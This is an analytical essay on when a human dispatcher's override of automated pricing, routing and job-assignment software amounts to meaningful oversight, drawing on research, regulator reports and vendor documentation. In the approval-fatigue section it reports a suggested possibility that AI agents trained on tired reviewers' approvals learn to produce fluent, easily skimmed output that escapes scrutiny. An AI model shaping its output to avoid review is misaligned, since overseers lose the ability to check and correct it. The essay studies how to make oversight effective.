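# Human override of automated pricing, routing and job assignment: what makes a dispatcher's oversight meaningful

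## How prices, routes and jobs are set automatically, and where a dispatcher can step in

Automated dispatch is the use of software to set prices, plan routes and assign jobs in transport services. Ride-hailing firms, delivery companies, freight carriers and emergency services use it. Often a human dispatcher supervises the software's decisions while the service is running and may change them. An override occurs when the dispatcher changes or rejects a decision the software has made or proposed.

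A dispatcher's oversight is meaningful when the dispatcher can detect a bad decision, has the power and time to change it, and does so when the case calls for it. A dispatcher who has a formal place in the process but no real ability to change the results provides only nominal oversight. Tools, staffing and authority all affect which kind a company has. This section starts with how the software reaches its decisions, because that determines what a dispatcher might know better and what there is to change.

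### Setting a price

Uber (2018), in slides about its ride-hailing marketplace, described continually forecasting demand and the number of available drivers for a given place and time horizon. It acknowledged that even a good forecast does not determine how to respond to a coming imbalance. The usual response is surge pricing, which raises fares when an area has more riders than free drivers. Higher fares deter some riders and attract some drivers. Uber says surge pricing depends mainly on current supply and demand in small zones, but also on forecast conditions.

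In an invented example, the software expects 120 requests in a district over the next fifteen minutes at the ordinary fare, and 90 free drivers. Each 10% added to the fare loses 6 requests and attracts 4 drivers, so the software settles on a surcharge of 30%, which gives 102 of each. But the dispatcher has heard that a concert has been cancelled, and the true figure at the ordinary fare is 100 requests. The same calculation then gives a surcharge of 10%, so the error is in the software's demand forecast rather than its arithmetic.

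Real pricing systems use more inputs than this. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied trip records from 258 Uber drivers in the UK and report that the passenger's price and the driver's fee have varied independently since Uber brought dynamic pricing to London in early 2023. Uber calculates both from the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the probability that either side cancels, and other factors that it does not disclose. Anyone who lowers a fare by hand therefore cannot assume that the driver's pay moves with it. Uber says that its team does intervene in prices across whole areas, capping surge pricing when circumstances warrant it, for example during a major emergency.

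### Planning a route

Route planning starts from a travel-time matrix, a table of the estimated minutes between every pair of places on the day's list. A routing engine calculates each time by finding the quickest path on a map that records the speed and turn restrictions for every stretch of road, and perhaps live or past congestion. A second program, the solver, then uses the table to look for a good order of stops. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, so nobody checks the solver's answer by trying the alternatives.

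The best routes depend on what the firm wants to achieve. Google's *車両ルートに関する問題*, the Japanese edition of its guide to vehicle routing, points out that if the aim is to minimise total distance and there are no other constraints, the best solution is to have a single vehicle make all the stops. A firm that wants to finish all its deliveries as early as possible should instead minimise the longest single route. Routes must also satisfy constraints, such as how much each vehicle can carry and the hours when each customer expects a visit.

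A dispatcher who sees a strange route therefore has two possible explanations to check. An entry in the table may be factually wrong, because a road has closed or a loading bay is full. Or the table may be right, and the route may serve an aim that the dispatcher does not share or does not know about.

### Assigning drivers to jobs

The simplest way to assign jobs is to give each one, as it comes in, to the nearest free driver. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, which describes the matching system at the ride-hailing firm Lyft, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) show how this can lengthen pickups even with only two drivers. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and Driver B is two minutes away, so B gets the job. A minute later Rider 2 asks for a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. Rider 2 has to wait for A, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to Rider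 1 and B to Rider 2 would have taken 8.

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the unmatched requests and available drivers into a batch and matches them all together. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. *Deterministic and Random Bipartite Matching on General Networks* (2026) defines it as finding the one-to-one matching between two equal sets that gives the lowest total of a quantity measured for each pair. That quantity is often the pickup time. *Timing the Match* (2025), for instance, estimates pickup time by dividing the distance between driver and passenger by a speed, so the estimate is wrong whenever traffic on the way moves at a different speed.

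A batch of three drivers and three jobs is small enough to work through by hand. These are the pickup times in minutes:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Driver B | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Driver C | 9 | 9 | 6 |

There are six possible plans, with totals ranging from 16 to 28 minutes. The best one sends A to job 2, B to job 1 and C to job 3, for 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 minutes. A dispatcher looking at a map might think this plan is a mistake, because A is the closest driver to job 1. If the dispatcher forces A onto job 1, the best remaining plan sends B to job 2 and C to job 3, for 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 minutes. The override saves one minute at job 1 but adds five at job 2, so the total rises by four minutes.

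Now suppose a bridge on B's route to job 1 is closed, and the detour makes the trip 15 minutes instead of 5. The software has no report of the closure, so it still shows a total of 16 minutes for its plan, which will really take 5 + 15 + 6 = 26. The same override takes 20 minutes because nobody in it crosses the bridge, so it saves 6. The closure is private information, meaning something the dispatcher knows that the software does not take into account.

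Often the dispatcher will be unsure whether the bridge is closed, perhaps because a driver mentioned police cars near it. Let p be the probability that it is closed. The software's plan then takes 16 + 10p minutes on average, and the override takes 20 minutes whether or not the bridge is closed. The override is faster on average when p is above 0.4, so the dispatcher should force A onto job 1 only if she thinks a closure is more than 40% likely.

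If an override loses L minutes when the dispatcher is wrong and saves G minutes when she is right, it breaks even when the probability that she is right is L/(L + G). Here that is 4/10. If the detour had made B's trip 25 minutes long, the override would have saved 16 minutes and broken even at a 20% chance of closure. The dispatcher is well placed to judge how likely the closure is and how long the detour would take. She can't easily work out L, which depends on how every other driver would have to move, but the software can calculate it immediately.

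This sum makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It treats all minutes as equal, although a delay matters more if the passenger at job 1 is on the way to hospital. It also ignores what happens after the batch. Azagirre and colleagues explain that Lyft gives each possible pair a weight of its choosing, and that the system it rolled out in 2021 adjusts those weights using running estimates of what drivers will earn later. The system may choose a match with a long pickup because it leaves a car where the next customers will want one, but a dispatcher who sees only pickup minutes will not see that reason.

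### Three kinds of override

An output override replaces the system's decision, whether that is a price, a route or a driver. Forcing A onto job 1 is one example, and drag-and-drop editing of a planned route is another. *Route Editing*, from the routing firm NextBillion.ai, describes a tool for such editing that lets a user change the driver for a task or the order of stops and save the result.

In systems that run in repeated batches, the next run may undo an output override unless the override is protected. Dispatch Science's *Auto Dispatch* describes one form of protection. When a dispatcher takes an order away from a driver, the order returns to the automatic pool with an exception that prevents the software from offering it to the same driver again. In the example, barring B from job 1 gives the same 20-minute plan as forcing A onto it.

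With an input override, the dispatcher corrects a figure the software uses, such as a travel time or a demand forecast, and the software still makes the decision. If she changes B's trip to job 1 from 5 minutes to 15, the software solves the batch again and assigns A to job 1, B to job 2 and C to job 3, for a total of 20 minutes. The result is the same as before, but she did not have to find it herself. She can also account for uncertainty by entering an average. If she thinks a closure is 30% likely, the average trip is 8 minutes, and the software keeps its original plan. At 40%, the average is 9 minutes and the two plans tie, which is the same break-even point as before.

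The bigger advantage of an input override is that it can affect more than one job. If the tool lets the dispatcher mark the bridge as closed, the system also reroutes every later trip that would have crossed it. For the same reason, a mistaken entry can misroute many trips, as can a correct one that nobody removes when the bridge reopens.

A halt suspends automated decisions for an area, a period or a class of jobs and puts a stated fallback in their place. The dispatcher might switch off automatic assignment around the bridge for an hour and have staff give each job, in order, to the nearest free driver. Job 1 then goes to A at 4 minutes, job 2 to C at 9 and job 3 to B at 8. The total is 21 minutes, one more than with either of the other overrides, which raises the break-even probability to 50%. But the halt also protects against closures the dispatcher has not yet heard about.

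How well a halt works depends on what replaces the software. Uber makes this argument about prices, saying that reliability fell dramatically when Las Vegas banned surge pricing during the Covid emergency of 2020, and that the governor later created an exemption. Uber has an obvious interest in that account and gives no figures for it, but the general point holds, because someone still has to set a fare when the software is off.

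### In the loop and on the loop

A dispatcher can have the same override in two very different positions. She is in the loop when no decision takes effect without her action. She is on the loop when decisions take effect automatically and she can prevent, change or reverse them. If she is busy on the phone, three customers wait in the first case, while in the second B sets off for the closed bridge.

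Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having one on the loop. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs by default without her. An older scale of automation levels places a system that acts once a human approves directly below one that gives the human a limited time to veto, as if the second were only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux think the most important division on the scale lies between these two levels, and that the scale fails to mark it.

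Whether a dispatcher is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. DelivApp, a maker of courier dispatch software, describes a setting that automatically approves the multi-order trips its system builds. With the setting on, those trips go ahead without a dispatcher's approval, so the dispatcher is on the loop. The dispatcher is still in the loop for orders from outside the delivery area, which need a dispatcher's approval if the firm accepts them at all.

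Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop control into three kinds by timing. Synchronous control happens while the operation runs, as when a dispatcher watching the board pulls B off job 1 before B leaves. It is the only kind that can correct today's job 1. Asynchronous control comes afterwards, as when someone finds in a weekly review that pickups across the river keep running late and corrects the travel times for the future. Anticipatory control sets limits in advance and revises them with experience, for example a rule that no driver may cross the river for a pickup during flood warnings.

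Their most contentious claim is that human oversight proper is always a form of the second position, on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system's operations and intervene where necessary to substantially reduce its risks. Being a required step in the process does not by itself make someone an overseer. A dispatcher who must click "approve" three hundred times a shift, and does so without looking, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*.

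One objection is that a dispatcher who must approve every plan still seems to be overseeing the software if she reads each plan properly and rejects the one that goes over the bridge. Baum and Laux's account allows for this, because one person can both approve plans as part of the process and oversee it from outside. The disagreement is then largely about words. The substantive worry is that a person whose clicks keep the work moving has less distance from it, and Baum and Laux suggest that where one person must do both, someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions. Their argument also gives a good reason not to count approvals as evidence of oversight. A dispatcher's place in the causal chain does not show whether she has what she needs to be effective.

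### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

A dispatcher who approves decisions without looking may lack the time to check them. She may also be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept automated decisions without enough checking. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it performs better than they do.

In the bridge example, overriding the software's plan saves time on average only if the chance of a closure is above 40%. A dispatcher who thinks a closure is 80% likely but accepts the plan gets an average of 24 minutes instead of 20. One who thinks it is 10% likely but forces A onto job 1, because A is closer and the plan looks silly, takes 20 minutes when the plan would have averaged 17. The first error does not appear in a list of overrides, while the second appears there but looks like diligence.

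A single case doesn't prove either tendency. The second dispatcher may have known that the passenger at job 1 was ill, in which case she was right to override the calculation. A firm trying to correct one failing can also easily make the other worse, because anything that makes overriding easier helps both the dispatcher who knows about the bridge and the one who just dislikes the look of the plan. We need evidence to know how often real overrides are justified.

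### Two dispatch products in 2026

The descriptions below come from the vendors' own product documentation, which is a fair guide to which controls exist but does not show whether dispatchers have the time or permission to use them.

Microsoft sells Dynamics 365 Field Service to firms that send technicians to customers. The product's Scheduling Operations Agent proposes a new schedule when a dispatcher asks for one. Microsoft's *Use the Scheduling Operations Agent (preview)* describes it as a preview feature not meant for production use. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Optimize multiple resources with Scheduling Operations Agent* announced a public preview of a version that plans for several workers together.

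The dispatcher has most of her influence before Microsoft's software runs. She chooses whether to make the most of the technician's working time or put high-priority jobs first, and sets a planning period of up to 72 hours. She also decides whether the plan must respect skills, territories and promised arrival times. The software then shows the current and suggested schedules side by side, with the travel routes, and she can apply the suggestion, adjust the settings and try again, or cancel. Nothing changes until she applies it, so she is in the loop. She needs to check the suggestion carefully, because if she requires promised times to be respected, it drops any booking whose arrival window has already passed.

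The closed bridge would be a problem here because Microsoft states that the software does not account for live disruptions like accidents or road maintenance, though it can use past traffic patterns such as the morning rush hour. The settings Microsoft lists also don't include one for correcting the travel time of a single trip. A dispatcher who knows about the bridge can refuse the proposal or lock a booking so that the software has to plan around it.

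Microsoft's separate optimisation add-on, which the company recommends to firms that plan many schedules in batches, offers finer control of that last kind. A dispatcher can lock a booking to a person, a time or both. Microsoft's *Understand the booking lock option in Resource Scheduling Optimization* warns against using too many locks. In its example, Jeff works eight hours a day and two jobs are waiting, one of one hour and one of eight. With no locks, software set to maximise working hours gives him the eight-hour job. If a dispatcher has already locked the one-hour job to him, the longer job no longer fits and Jeff works only one hour that day. This is the same kind of loss as the 4 minutes in the three-driver example, but larger, and the dispatcher may never notice that the lock displaced the longer job.

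Onfleet, a delivery management product, offers output overrides that give the dispatcher more freedom to change the result. According to Onfleet's *Task Assignment*, she can drag a task to a driver or to a particular place in the driver's route, move tasks between drivers, unassign them, and redraw the order of stops on the map. The driver sees the same order in the mobile app.

In Onfleet, a dispatcher can select tasks and a criterion, such as the closest driver, and the software chooses the driver. According to Onfleet's *Auto Assignment*, the software considers only active drivers and adds the task to the end of the chosen driver's list. A firm can also trigger this process from its own systems without a dispatcher selecting anything. Her role is then to correct assignments after they are made rather than to start them.

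The second way is route optimisation, where the dispatcher can change some of the inputs. Onfleet's *Route Optimization* lists among these the expected minutes at each stop and the longest delay she will accept for a task. She also picks one of three modes. The strictest keeps to every delivery window and leaves out any task that would break one. She must then run the optimisation again or place the task by hand. Onfleet adds that the strict mode may miss solutions with less driving. A dispatcher who finds a route oddly long should check which mode produced it before she moves any stops by hand.

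## The view that a well-equipped dispatcher makes oversight real

The products described above give dispatchers very different controls, and some researchers hold that these differences largely determine whether oversight works. In their view, people who miss a bad decision often lack something they need to catch it, and an employer that provides it gets a real safeguard.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit version of this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Markus Langer, a psychologist who co-wrote that paper, has since developed the account with a larger group in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what an overseer needs in order to notice a problem and act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the same ideas in a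 TechDispatch report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). That report borrows its list of conditions from Sterz and colleagues, so the three works are closer to one view than to three independent findings.

None of them thinks that having just any human involved is enough. The EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself improve outcomes. One of its examples is an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which decided how much support each person got. Client advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

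Defenders of this view can attribute the failure in Poland to the employer, which gave people a duty and very little to carry it out with. A critic might instead cite the case as proof that human oversight fails. But if most known failures are like this one, they are weak evidence of how a properly equipped person would do.

### Four conditions, and designs that fail them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows when to take that action (epistemic access), she is able to go through with it (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). They claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The first three together also make her morally responsible. So on this account, a firm that gives its dispatcher an override button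 that doesn't work cannot hold her responsible for the harm it fails to stop.

Causal power means that the dispatcher can make a sufficient difference to the thing at risk. In the closed-bridge example from the previous section, she moves job 1 from driver B to driver A. A few seconds later the next optimisation run, still using the wrong travel time, gives the job back to B. Her change appeared on her screen but did not stop B from driving to the bridge.

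Sterz and colleagues call a control like this a pseudo-option. To give her a real option, the tool must keep her change in place through later runs until she lifts it, send it to the driver's phone, and show her whether it arrived in time. An option still counts as real if it has drawbacks. Halting all assignments around the bridge for an hour may annoy customers, but it keeps cars away.

Epistemic access means that the dispatcher knows enough about the decision she faces, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each control would do. In the bridge case, she needs to see that B's route crosses the river, that the software expects a 5-minute trip, and that giving the job to A will add four minutes if the bridge is open. A board showing only a job number, a driver's name and a green tick fails this condition, because nothing on it links job 1 to what she knows about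 the bridge. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. In dispatch the input often matters more, because a wrong travel time produces a plan that looks ordinary.

Gaube and colleagues break the same requirement into three stages: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. The closure might be reported only in a police system that the firm never connected to the board. It might appear on the board as one of ninety identical yellow alerts. Or the dispatcher might see "low confidence" beside job 1 and not know whether the doubt concerns the road or the customer's address. These faults need different repairs. Adding an alert would supply the missing report, but it would also make every alert on the board harder to notice.

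Self-control means that the dispatcher can choose any course open to her and follow it through. It depends largely on her working conditions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. A dispatcher faces the same problem if she must watch a board for eight hours without a break to step in twice. A better tool would let her look away safely and alert her to doubtful cases.

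A dispatcher has fitting intentions, meaning ones that suit her role, if she wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the other interests involved. She could fall short through malice, but a more common cause is conflicting duties, as when her manager judges her on average pickup time and also expects her to keep drivers out of floodwater. A tool can make this worse if it opens a report form whenever she overrides it but not when she accepts its output. Sterz and colleagues expect that some people will then leave a bad output alone because they doubt they could justify changing it. They also mention that people with badly designed jobs may override the system to feel needed.

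### What the EDPS asks of software, operators and employers

The EDPS recommends that the system's decisions be explainable and its interface clear. It prefers systems that follow rules a person can read. Where a system is too complex for that, explanations generated afterwards can help, although the EDPS accepts that they sometimes increase overreliance. A clear interface includes handing over control early enough for a person to react and not showing her more than she can absorb. For a dispatcher, that might mean a warning about job 1 while B is still parked, with the travel time and the alternative driver beside it and the other details a click away.

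It also requires the operator to have fitting intentions and enough expertise in the field to challenge the system. Someone who has never worked with the city's traffic may have no reason to doubt the 5-minute estimate.

The other five recommendations are for the employer. The EDPS wants stable and fair working conditions, enough time to review decisions, and an organisation that treats oversight as a serious safeguard. It also wants firms not to make the overseer a scapegoat when the system fails, and to include real examples of failure in training. It cites research that found direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. A delivery firm could, for example, have its dispatchers replay the assignments from last winter's floods, including the software's mistakes.

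The EDPS also suggests ways to back up a lone operator, such as outside audits, reviews of sampled decisions and a second person who checks the first. A second check is practical before a firm suspends surge pricing across a city, but hardly practical when a driver must leave within seconds. The EDPS admits that reviewing samples finds mistakes only after they have taken effect.

Only two of the nine recommendations concern the software. This suggests that a firm that has bought an excellent dispatch tool would still have most of the recommendations to carry out, though the count doesn't measure their importance.

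### Are the four conditions enough?

The EDPS doesn't repeat the strong claim that the conditions are jointly sufficient. It presents them only as necessary. It also replaces self-control with "agency", the operator's ability to override when appropriate, which it says requires that she not have to fear her employer's reaction. A bored dispatcher whose manager welcomes overrides has agency in this sense but may still lack self-control.

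A dispatcher might have working controls and every relevant figure on her board, be wide awake and want to help. Whenever a driver mentions police near the bridge, she puts the chance of a closure at 80%, when it is actually 10%. Each time, she forces A onto job 1, which at the true odds loses three minutes on average. She makes the service worse even though she seems to meet all four conditions.

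Sterz and colleagues could answer that she lacks sufficient knowledge, since she is wrong about how often the bridge closes. That saves the claim, but "sufficient" now means knowing enough to be right most of the time. Establishing that requires a record of her decisions and their outcomes, and inspecting her tool can't provide one. They leave competence out of their definition because a competent person is more likely to meet the other conditions, but here the effectiveness of her oversight seems to depend mostly on her competence.

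Another difficulty is that the definitions concern a person in a single decision situation, while a dispatcher may face thousands in a shift. Suppose the software makes 2,000 assignments in eight hours and a proper check takes 40 seconds. A dispatcher who does nothing else can check only 720 of them, or 36%, even though she could correct any one of the 2,000.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the cases worth reviewing. This will help with assignments that look doubtful in the data. But the software has no report of the closed bridge, so B's trip to job 1 looks like a routine 5-minute pickup. A filter that relies on the same data will miss the cases where the dispatcher's private information matters most. She would need a way to search for them herself, for example by drawing a box around the bridge and listing every trip routed through it.

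Gaube and colleagues instead propose spreading oversight over several layers. The dispatcher doesn't have to catch everything, because other staff look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. This is sensible, but it changes the thesis, because the safeguard is now a well-equipped organisation that includes the dispatcher.

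The view also risks being impossible to disprove. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the standard can vary with the context, and they don't settle how effective oversight must be. After any failure, a defender can find some condition that was missing. A fairer test would specify the equipment in advance and check whether dispatchers who have it produce better results than the software alone. None of the three works reports such a test. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped people think through roles and risks, but they did not measure whether oversight improved.

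### Can a screen supply attention and good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this view. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one usually affects. The five that are features of the technology, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, all affect causal power or epistemic access, but none affects self-control or fitting intentions. Those two conditions depend on things like training, motivation, exhaustion and job design. The list is based on considered judgement rather than measurement, and they say that parts of it need empirical research.

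Faas, Kerstan and colleagues are more hopeful about the interface in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They ran four workshops in which small groups of computer scientists or psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on looking for undeserved points once they understood the system's weaknesses. When they designed their own interfaces, they wanted to know exactly what their job was, see how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful and stay in touch with other overseers.

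A dispatch tool could likewise give the dispatcher responsibility for a few difficult zones instead of a stream of approvals, and show her an hour later whether moving job 1 had saved time. That might well keep her more interested. But the participants were saying what they would like after a short exercise, and the workshops did not test whether such an interface keeps anyone alert through a long shift.

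The EDPS describes a more direct way to keep operators attentive. Security scanners can insert a fake threat into an X-ray image at unpredictable moments and immediately show the operator whether she caught it. A dispatch system could do the same by inserting a deliberately bad assignment, provided it never reached a driver. The EDPS gives no figures for how well the technique works.

A dispatcher's intentions are harder to influence through a screen, because much of what shapes them comes from the employer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. In the EDPS's judgement, staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory. They were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because performance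 targets rewarded volume, and a better display would not have changed those targets.

Staff may also side with their employer even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS reports field experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave AI recommendations to professionals in recruitment and lending, with 1,400 participants overall. Participants did not favour recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias over those from another system, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A dispatcher who sees a lucrative surcharge in a flooded district might also put the company first, even if her screen clearly explains how the software calculated it.

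### What people do when they may adjust a forecast

There is good experimental evidence that a control can change people's willingness to use an algorithm at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in the 2018 volume of *Management Science*), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict real American high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. A student at 70 had done better than about 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They were paid more for smaller errors.

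In the first study, with 288 participants, the researchers randomly varied how much people could change the model's 20 forecasts if they chose to use it. Another group didn't have to choose whether to use the model, but saw its forecasts and could use them as they liked. In the second study, with 816 participants, the researchers tested smaller and smaller limits on these changes.

| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
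|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 32% |
| Study 1: up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Study 1: any amount, on 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Study 2: none | 47% |
| Study 2: up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Study 2: up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Study 2: up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

People who could change the forecasts also ended up with smaller errors, but mainly because more of them used the model. A third study, with 818 participants, shows more clearly what effect the changes themselves had. In its second round, people chose their own method after some practice. The average error was 24.50 percentiles for those who relied on their own predictions, 20.25 for those who adjusted the model freely, 18.20 for those who used it unchanged, and 17.90 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles. The difference between the last two figures is small enough to be chance. Because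 people picked their methods, the groups may also have differed in other ways, but the first round, which assigned methods at random, had similar results. Free adjustment did significantly worse than the model alone, and limited adjustment did about as well.

So the experiments do not show that people's changes were good. They also do not show that a dispatcher's changes would be bad, because the participants saw only the nine facts that the model used. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when a forecaster knows something important that the algorithm does not. Knowing that a bridge is closed is an example.

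The finding is useful to a firm whose dispatchers ignore good software and assign every job from memory, since letting them adjust the software's plans may persuade them to start from those plans. The benefit for oversight is less clear. In the third study, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round later chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. That was reasonable because this model did outperform them, but a firm employs a dispatcher partly to notice when the software is wrong.

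The last row of the table shows that 68% of people chose to use the model when they could move its forecast by only 2 percentiles, even though it was typically off by 17.5. Almost as many chose it as when they could move the forecast by 10. This is the most awkward result for designers of override tools, because dispatchers may be just as content with a button that changes very little. To find out whether its dispatchers' button gives them causal power, a firm has to check whether B turned round before the bridge.

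## The view that individual overrides should be limited

A firm could instead respond to failures like the one in Poland by relying less on its dispatchers. On this view, dispatchers should rarely change individual prices, routes and assignments, and only within limits the firm has set beforehand. Those limits, along with regular reviews of how the software behaves across many jobs, would provide most of the firm's protection.

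The case for limiting individual overrides consists of four arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. It draws on people with different aims. One was looking for ways to help the operators of industrial plants, another wants governments to stop relying on human reviewers, and a third, a software vendor, wants to sell automation.

### Changing one job affects others

Software assigns a batch of jobs together, so changing one assignment usually changes others. In the three-driver example, forcing A onto job 1 saved a minute there and added five at job 2. Price changes have similar side effects. In the earlier surge example, each 10% added to the fare attracts 4 drivers. If a dispatcher sees a queue outside a stadium and raises the surcharge from 10% to 30%, 8 more drivers come, some of them perhaps from other districts. Customers in those districts then wait longer, which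 the dispatcher may not notice while watching the stadium.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason to doubt that anyone can check such plans as they appear. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that when designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person and takes more dimensions into account. The operator therefore can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. She doubted even that, since it is unclear whose decision should stand in a disagreement if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

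This is a good argument against a dispatcher who overrides a plan because it looks odd. It is weaker against one who knows a bridge is closed, because she is disputing a travel time rather than the software's arithmetic.

The firm can also deal with side effects without restricting the dispatcher. It can let her correct the travel time and have the software make the new plan, or show her how a change would affect job 2 before she confirms it. Limits set in advance have side effects too. A rule that stops drivers crossing the river during a flood warning leaves customers on the far bank with fewer cars. So the argument applies mainly to tools that let a dispatcher move jobs without showing her what else will change.

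### Skills fade when the software does the work

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that an expert operator who has only been monitoring a process may take over with a beginner's skill, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

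Knowledge also fades when people seldom use it. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

Operators also need to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Similarly, a dispatcher who has been assigning jobs all afternoon knows which drivers are about to finish and which district has been short of cars since four o'clock, while one who steps in only when an alarm sounds has to decide without that knowledge.

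Attention is another difficulty. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults, though someone must then notice when the alarms fail.

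This suggests that a firm should not count on a dispatcher to catch a fault that occurs twice a year. That isn't a reason to limit her overrides, because a dispatcher who is allowed to change three jobs a week gets less practice than one who changes thirty a shift. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

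Bainbridge suggested giving operators more practice, either by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or by giving them time on a simulator. A dispatcher could assign the jobs in one quiet district by hand for half an hour a day. Many dispatchers also have more to do than the operator of a steady chemical plant, since drivers break down and customers cancel all the time. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced. Her warning therefore applies most strongly to a service that runs almost without human changes, which strict limits on overrides would produce.

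### Approval becomes routine

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Users repeatedly approve the agent's next action until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of such systems weakens the critical thinking and expertise that a reviewer needs.

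They describe how this could get worse over time. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, so the system may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which then get less scrutiny. The same could happen in dispatch if a firm treated every accepted assignment as correct. A dispatcher who approved B's trip over the closed bridge without reading it would be training the software to treat the plan as good. But the firm also knows when B arrived, and if it trains its software on actual pickup times, the dispatcher's approval matters much less.

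Dispatch vendors also make the argument about volume. Bhattacharya (2026), head of content at the dispatch software company Locus, writes in *Human-in-the-Loop vs Full Autonomy* that an operation makes thousands of decisions an hour and that asking people to approve them all produces "oversight theater". Locus's product would replace those approvals, and the post cites no study of dispatchers. Mitchell and colleagues draw on much more research, but much of the recent work they cite concerns people using chatbots or supervising AI that writes software. They offer the training loop only as a possibility.

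Bainbridge quotes H. W. Sinaiko, who reported in 1972 on people who shared assignment decisions with a computer. They let the computer make most of the assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A rushed dispatcher might therefore override too much instead of approving everything. Both are worrying, because her workload affects a decision that should depend only on the facts of the job.

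The argument is strongest against requiring a dispatcher to approve every decision, and weaker when decisions take effect automatically and she changes a few of them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to state what a system may do without approval, not to reduce the human role but to let people concentrate on decisions that need judgement. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewing related actions together. For example, a dispatcher who reviewed forty assignments as one change to the board might notice that six of them cross the river.

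They also propose planting known errors and giving a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. A firm could reduce that risk by telling the dispatcher immediately which errors it had planted, as the security scanners described by the EDPS do.

### A person without control can take the blame

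The most serious objection to relying on individual overrides is that they can help a firm justify a flawed system and avoid blame for the harm it does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they can't. People tend to override algorithms "in detrimental ways". The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool and answer its critics by pointing to the employee who may overrule it. When the tool does harm, the blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to that employee.

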